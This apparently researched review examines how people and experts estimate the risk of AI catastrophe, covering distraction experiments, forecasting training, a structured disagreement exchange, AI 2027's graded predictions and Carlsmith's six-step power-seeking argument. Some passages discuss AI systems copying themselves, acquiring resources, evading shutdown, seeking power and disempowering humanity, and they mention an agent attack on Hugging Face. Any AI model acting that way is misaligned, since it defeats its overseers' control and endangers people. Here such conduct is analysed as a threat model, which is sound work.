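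Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%, more than any other intervention, but none of the eleven increased tree planting. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites the gain in belief to defend making climate change feel closer, while *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that this alone changes behaviour. Both can be true, because a small gain in belief need not lead to action.

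The climate experiments suggest another possible explanation for Menon and Zhang's null result. Perhaps people who read about 2026 relied on their fears and people who read about 2060 relied on their general beliefs about technology, but the two groups were equally worried on average. Researchers could test this by measuring fear and general beliefs and seeing which better predicts concern at each date, but nobody seems to have done so for AI.

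### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Other experiments vary which AI danger people read about. According to the distraction argument, attention to a distant catastrophe will reduce concern about present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a blunt version from a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite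 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone.

Participants in the first experiment rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they had participants in the second experiment rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings relative to the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

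| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing one, and if anything more capable of causing present harms too. The only hint that it distracted them from present harms is the 0.42-point fall in May. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all the effects were zero, three or four tests would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. After correction for multiple testing, this result just missed the threshold (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. The results also fit *Between promise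 and peril* (Tang, Ou and Zheng, 2025), an interview study in which 30 users of generative AI saw near and distant risks at the same time.

The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about how a few headlines affect a reader's concern. But it is mostly about money, talent and political attention, which are limited, so giving more to one risk can leave less for another, whereas a survey participant can rate both bias and extinction an 8. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

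In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, these ratings mean that a threat to humanity's existence would matter no more than biased decisions or lost jobs. This resembles Hanson's remark that extinction may seem no big deal in far mode. The scale may just as well explain the result, since someone who rates the impact of misinformation at 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

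### Messages that mobilise

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Because people had to choose, they couldn't give every danger a high score.

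Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate. The ranking of themes only partly supports this, because weapons of mass destruction scored higher than mental health, which is much closer to most people's lives. The wording of a single message can also affect a theme's score when the theme has only three. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the mental-health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that as many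 people chose its messages as rejected them. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth as explanations, but the survey tested neither.

The survey was research for a campaign. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They regard existential risk as real but propose talking about jobs and children because this could create demand for regulation. A message can create that demand without giving an accurate picture of the risks. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that vivid stories can make people overestimate how common a harm is, yet recommend stories of present-day harms "regardless of how common they may be". Even the winning theme, jobs, may not produce much action, since people in the focus groups cared about it but often saw retraining as their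 own responsibility.

Campaigns may still be able to talk about catastrophe if they leave it until last. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the polling firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The story that worked began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how the public would respond, but the result suggests that a recent incident can connect current problems to a distant danger.

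### What experts know and what they picture

Public opinion says little about why researchers disagree. A voter who finds extinction remote may never have heard an argument for it, while a machine-learning researcher may have heard several and found a flaw. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about what they knew and believed. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

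Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about goals that most agents would share, or had only heard the name. 58% were equally unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

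Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, may have produced much of this correlation, since they know the terms and worry about the risks. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

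Field also tried to change the experts' minds. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a calm summary by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the vivid scenario changed them no more than the *Wired* article did. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects (above about d = 0.8).

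The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would come to seek self-preservation. Field compares the clusters to Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers, because experts in the second cluster speculated more about future systems and fewer of them worked in engineering. The two groups seem to picture advanced AI differently.

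One result counts against the distance explanation. Field asked whether AGI, defined in the survey as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.9 and academics 3.2. Safety researchers were also more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI. If distance caused abstract thinking, the people who see AGI as close should think about it most concretely, but they were the most familiar with the theoretical concepts. However, the question mixes distance with worry, and with a response rate of about 10%, the experts who answered may not be typical.

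Experts can think that a danger deserves attention and still worry more about others, so their answers also depend on how researchers ask. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But when Ananya Karanam, at University College London, read thousands of AI researchers' written reflections, existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% were most worried about it.

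### How easily a stated probability moves

The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe can change within an hour, even though they look more precise than answers about worry. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on why superhuman AI could kill everyone, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched before-and-after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

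People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their probability estimates by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to people's estimates, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher ones. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the change could reflect good arguments, a persuasive speaker or a wish to agree with him.

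Even a stable answer would not show that people were well calibrated, since extinction can happen only once. Confidence also rose in this audience, most of all among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. But people can feel clearer about a subject without being more accurate, and Hanson would expect newcomers especially to place too much trust in a clear theory they have just heard for the first time.

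## Training and forecasting procedures tested against bias

Forecasters can try to correct their overconfidence about AI without knowing what causes it. Psychologists have tested several procedures that might help, but mostly on questions whose answers become known within a year.

### Probability training

The best trials were part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to take a short course or no course. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

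The course took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in it. For Berlusconi, they might ask how often Italian governments had fallen within a few months. The course also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and experts, to extend past trends, and to watch for overconfidence and a tendency to notice only confirming evidence.

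Mellers and colleagues used the doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. In the middle weeks of each question, untrained people who worked alone scored 0.40 in the first year, and people with probability training scored 0.36. In the second year the scores were 0.39 and 0.36. The benefit lasted for months after a single session, although forecasters could review the material at any time. The project continued the comparison for four years, with at most an hour of training, and the trained group's scores were 6% to 11% better each year.

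An hour's course makes a typical forecaster slightly better, but not a superforecaster, and other factors mattered more. In the first year, untrained people who worked in teams scored 0.33 in the middle weeks, a bigger improvement on 0.40 than the course produced. In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into elite teams, and they scored 0.19. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

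### One session against several biases

IARPA also paid for a detective game in which the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes judgements that are prone to bias. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased their choices were and practises on new problems. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people to play the game for about an hour or to watch a half-hour video about the same biases.

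In the first experiment, 243 people finished the session and 196 took another test eight weeks later. The game reduced average bias scores by 46% immediately and by 35% after eight weeks, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. In a second experiment, on different biases, the reductions after twelve weeks were 24% for the game and 19% for the video.

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar problems. The test used six types of problem to measure confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the game taught only three of those types. Eight weeks later, players still did better on the other three than they had before training (d = 0.65). The experiments had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before, but that can't explain why the game usually worked better than the video.

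Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the study of such biases, doubted that training would help people once nobody was reminding them to watch for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this on 290 business students in Paris in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The students signed up to play the game on various dates. In an ordinary class, held when some had played it and others had not, they decided whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Only students who compared two graphs with different scales would see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

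Of the untrained students, 72% wrongly decided to race, compared with 59% of the trained ones, a relative reduction of 19% (one version of the abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match the raw figures). Among the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63% decided to race, but this group is too small to show by itself that the benefit lasted that long.

The students chose their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the result held when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this, and also when they compared only students who had played within a few days of the class. In 2024 the team acknowledged in an article for PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that this was a single field experiment and needed replication. Most trained students still made the wrong choice, even though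 they had all the evidence they needed in front of them, and people forecasting an AI catastrophe don't have such evidence.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Considering the opposite is a much simpler method. Before settling on a probability, the forecaster writes down reasons why the favoured answer might be wrong and adjusts the estimate. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people answering general-knowledge questions were less overconfident if they first wrote down a reason against their answer, but not if they wrote down a reason for it.

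In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not stop them from favouring the study they agreed with. Asking them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced this bias. An AI safety researcher could ask the same question about an experiment in which a model behaves well, or about an argument that future models will behave badly.

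Considering alternative outcomes can backfire if people have to think of too many. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult and judged the actual outcome to have been more inevitable. One or two good objections may therefore improve a forecast more than a long list.

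In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for planning teams, everyone imagines that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and the group collects the reasons and changes the plan. In a 1989 experiment, people produced more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but nobody checked whether the reasons were right. That experiment is the source of the claim, often made for premortems, that they make people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong.

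In 2010, Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem on 178 people assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. But nobody carried out the plan, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was justified. A premortem could be useful to a company that thinks its safety measures will work. Someone who is certain of catastrophe would instead have to imagine a world that is doing well in 2100 and explain how it got there.

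### Reference classes for trams and for AI

The standard use of the outside view is in planning large building projects. In reference class forecasting, planners collect similar finished projects, work out how far each exceeded its budget, and add enough to their estimate to cover most overruns of that size. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method for transport projects, and the British government adopted it in 2004.

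One of the first uses of reference class forecasting was on a tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected a basic cost of about £256 million and added a quarter for surprises, for a total of £320 million. The forecast based on past rail projects instead added 57% to the basic cost, for an 80% chance of staying within budget, which came to about £400 million. The tram eventually cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. This forecast was closer than the planners' estimate but still much too low. A single project can't show how well the method works, and governments don't randomly assign projects to forecasting methods, so the evidence consists mostly of records like this one.

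For AI, it is much less clear which past cases are similar. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, about 75 years away. When an event has rarely or never happened, a common rule is to add one to the number of times it occurred, add two to the number of opportunities, and divide the first total by the second. The table applies this rule to the first two classes and uses the observed share for the others.

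| Reference class | Record | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 75-year periods since humans appeared | About 4,000, with no extinction | 1/4,002, or 0.025% |
| Technologies that people feared would end the world | Perhaps 10, with no extinction | 1/12, or 8% |
| Large mammals in Africa after modern humans appeared | About a fifth of the groups died out | 20% |
| Large mammals in Australia after humans arrived | More than four-fifths died out | Over 80% |

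The answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and each class has obvious faults. People have never shared the planet with a more intelligent species, so their long survival is weak evidence of how they would fare alongside one. If the list of feared technologies had 100 entries, the second answer would fall to about 1%. The mammals died out over thousands of years, and a changing climate may have contributed. The last two answers also assume that AI much more capable than people will arrive in time.

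A forecaster can combine the classes, but the answer then depends on the weights. If there is a 90% chance that such AI arrives by 2100, the African figure falls to 18%. Someone who gives that class a weight of only 5%, and assigns zero risk to every other class, still gets an estimate of 0.9%. To get 0.1%, they would have to give it a weight of about half a per cent. The outside view shows how confidently a person with a very low estimate must be rejecting the comparison with other species, though it doesn't settle the question.

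### Help from a language model

Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested language models as forecasting assistants with 991 people, who each answered six questions about near-term events. One group could consult a strong model of the time, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both versions of the strong model improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group.

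Since even the deliberately biased assistant helped, much of the benefit probably came from information or from having something to argue with, rather than from removing bias. The assistant with good instructions looked better than the biased one when the researchers left out one unusual question (41% against 29%), but they had not planned that analysis in advance. The models dated from 2023, so current ones might help more. On AI risk, though, models also have no outcomes to learn from, and they were trained on the same arguments that the people they advise have read.

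### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people who had argued in its 2022 tournament had not come closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 unworried participants were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament.

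The unworried participants first read the case for AI risk, including essays by Holden Karnofsky. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator, in which they summarised each other's views. They also looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

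Hardly anyone changed their mind. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) fell from 25% to 20%, and the unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. No comparison group spent the eight weeks without debating, so even this small change may have had little to do with the discussion.

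Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median chance that AI would surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then was 90% in the unworried group and 88% in the worried group. But the unworried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. The two groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years.

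The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the unworried ones usually distrusted such arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This supports the idea that the split comes from different standards of evidence. It doesn't rule out psychological distance as a cause, since the unworried group also placed most of the danger further in the future.

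### Events that would change their minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible decisive events. To compare the best of them, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely each event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. An event is informative if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimated risk a lot. The table shows median answers for six of the events. The figures in a row may not be exactly consistent, because each median may come from a different person.

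| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not | Unworried: chance of event | Unworried: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
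| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people who shared its views. Participants expected that anything that could convince people they trusted would also convince them, and probably didn't mean that they would simply copy those people.

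Learning whether evaluators had found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown would be expected to reduce the groups' disagreement more than the answer to any other question considered, but only slightly. In one typical pair, the forecasters put the risk at 22.9% and 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would widen to 30.3 points if evaluators found these abilities and narrow to 19.2 if they didn't. The pair's average forecast gives such a finding about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points, only about one point less than the original. Most of the expected narrowing would come from the more worried forecaster lowering their estimate after years without such a finding.

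At least one of the six events now appears to have happened. The mathematical question covered the Millennium Prize problems and Hilbert's unsolved problems, and the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, is on both lists. Formally, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would decide whether the proof counts. The unworried group had thought such an event twice as likely as the worried group did. By their own forecasts, it should change both groups' views very little, making the worried group slightly less worried and the unworried group very slightly more worried.

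The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to two of the other questions but does not clearly resolve either. The agents acquired computing power, but the attack alone does not establish that they could copy themselves or evade shutdown in the wild. The question about disabling a power-seeking AI lists autonomous hacking as an example of power-seeking, but it also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system, and stopping an evaluation may not count.

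Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would do little to change their estimates, yet several lowered them when policymakers began to pay attention. Estimates also varied with how long participants had to think. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. The worried group's median estimate was 37% with about ten minutes to think and 17% with about an hour. One participant in this group said 90% and another 6%.

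### Whether the methods transfer

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. People forecasting extinction by 2100 get no such feedback. The course also relied on base rates, which are easier to find for governments than for superintelligence. Superforecasters have used these habits with great success, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated short-term AI progress even more than the experts did.

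Training might still help indirectly. The exchange turned a dispute about 2100 into questions about 2030, which are closer to the kind that training helps with. Forecasters could practise on these and learn from the results, though the answers would settle only a small part of the dispute.

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they improve judgement, strongest first. The last column ranks them by how well they suit forecasts of AI catastrophe. This second ranking is a judgement, since no trial has compared the methods on this problem.

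| Method | Evidence that it improves judgement | Rank for fit to AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability training | Large randomised trials on real events over four years | 3: useful habits, but few base rates |
| Help from a language model | One randomised trial with six short-range questions | 6: no record on this kind of question |
| One-session game | Randomised comparison with a video, and one field study | 5: helps most when good evidence is available |
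| Considering the opposite | Small laboratory experiments | 2: needs neither feedback nor past cases |
| Reference class forecasting | Records of past projects, without random assignment | 4: exposes assumptions but gives no stable answer |
| Premortem | One trial, which measured only confidence | 7: suits plans better than probabilities |
| Structured exchange | 22 people and no comparison group | 1: finds questions that can be checked sooner |

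The structured exchange fits the problem best because it identified which observations each side would accept as evidence, even though it changed few minds. Considering the opposite takes almost no effort and counters both alarm and complacency, so forecasters have little reason to wait for better trials before using it.

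## Making the distant future concrete

Distance barely affected abstraction in the multilab study, so we can't assume that countering its effect with concrete detail will improve forecasts about advanced AI. Detail should help if people reason badly about advanced AI because they think about it too abstractly, but each way of adding detail needs its own evidence.

### Why detailed stories persuade

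Every detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true. If a story about AI has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible may still think the whole story will probably happen. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

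Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people, most of them professional forecasters or planners, at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the combination seemed more than three times as likely as the break alone, even though it was less likely. Each participant saw only one version, which made the mistake harder to notice. Someone who reads a single vivid scenario about AI also has no other version to compare it with.

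Scenarios can also inflate estimates for several futures at once. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that when experts on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. For example, if an expert gives a 50% chance that Quebec stays in Canada on the same terms, 40% that it stays on new terms and 40% that it leaves, the total is 130%. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100%, but doesn't show which story the expert found too convincing.

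The exercise affected foxes more than hedgehogs. Foxes usually benefit from an open mind. According to Jason Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, when surprised, foxes changed their opinions by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The same openness probably made it easier for foxes to believe one good story after another.

### "AI 2027" and its early milestones

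The best-known detailed scenario about AI is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up AI research. During 2027, these systems go from automating all coding to being superintelligent.

The title *AI 2027* suggests a firmer forecast than its authors held. Scott Alexander, one of them, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That implies about a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly, and a smaller chance that they also unfold as the scenario describes.

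The AI Futures Project wanted its AI 2027 scenario to be checkable. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and then speed up or slow down their expectations for the rest. Forecasters can use this method without believing that the scenario will come true. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* praises the scenario for turning vague worries into dated claims.

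Some of the sharpest doubts came from within the project. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, had expected superhuman AI coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had much longer timelines and said the bottleneck for AI agents was "Actually making it work".

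The first outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, though it noted that these were the easiest to verify. The AI 2027 authors' own grading, from February 2026, was more mixed.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
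| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally instead gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was either slightly ahead of the scenario or at 66% of its pace, because the graph that the authors first shared contained an error. A reader of the LessWrong version contrasted the rigorous grading of the numbers with the treatment of the qualitative claims.

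Forecasters who hadn't written a scenario made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. The short-range forecasts in "AI 2027" were not obviously worse for being part of a detailed story, but the comparison is too loose to show that writing the story helped.

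The February grading is also out of date. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the longest software task AI could complete that year already looked clearly too low by early March. The pace since then may be closer to the scenario's. But the milestones graded so far come from early in the scenario, and its most important claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year, has not been tested. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding alone was 2029.

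Early successes should still make the whole story more likely. If the first two of five steps have happened and the other three each remain 80% likely, the chance of the whole story rises from 33% to 51%. It should rise further if the successes suggest that the authors understand what is driving events.

### Unpacking an event

People's estimates also change when they split an event into parts, even if they don't tell a story about it. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their formula, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s is the support for each, or how strong the evidence for it seems.

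Suppose the support for an AI catastrophe is 1 and the support for avoiding one is 4. The judged probability of a catastrophe is 1/5, or 20%. If someone lists several ways a catastrophe could happen, and its support doubles, the judged probability rises to 2/6, or 33%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. If they then list ways people could prevent it, still without learning anything new, and the support for avoiding it doubles to 8, the judged probability falls back to 2/10, or 20%.

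Doctors make this mistake about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students in Toronto estimated the man's chance of either surviving his hospital stay or dying during it, and their answers of 78% and 21% added up to 99%.

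In a third experiment, 59 physicians at Stanford diagnosed a woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Others saw a list with three more conditions, such as appendicitis, and gave those three and any unnamed conditions a combined 69%. They gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, a 16% chance, while physicians with the short list gave it 31%. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail, and they suggest that listing the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis may reduce overconfidence. An AI forecaster who describes six kinds of catastrophe should likewise describe several ways things could go well.

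Listing possibilities doesn't always raise an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked students questions such as how likely it was that a girl who loved her stuffed animals hated some types of pets. The average answer was 56%. It hardly changed when the questions mentioned a typical example, such as tarantulas, but fell to 45% when they mentioned an atypical one, such as horses. Mentioning a strange route to catastrophe may therefore make catastrophe seem less likely overall, as "whirling knives" may have done for Carlsmith.

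### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith split catastrophe into six required steps and used them to estimate its probability at 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. He considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks such as science and strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. Nate Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* with his own rough numbers for the same steps. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

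| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
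| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares worried that the number of steps had produced the low answer. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so with n steps the combined probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Soares called this the multi-stage fallacy and gave the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

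Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. For example, a forecaster might consider two worlds equally likely. In one, AI is dangerous and society is careless, so each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance. In the other, each step has a 50% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 72.5% likely, and 0.725⁵ is 20%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.5⁵, or about 40%. By the time four steps have happened, the forecaster is very probably in the dangerous world and should give the fifth a 92% chance.

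Carlsmith had already acknowledged these problems. He warned that people may fail to imagine how much the earlier premises, if true, would change their minds, that extra premises tend to lower the result, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. His answer was about 1% with low inputs and about 40% with high ones. But when he used three premises instead of six, he still got about 5%. This counts a little against Soares's explanation, though Carlsmith knew his first answer and was trying to keep the two answers consistent.

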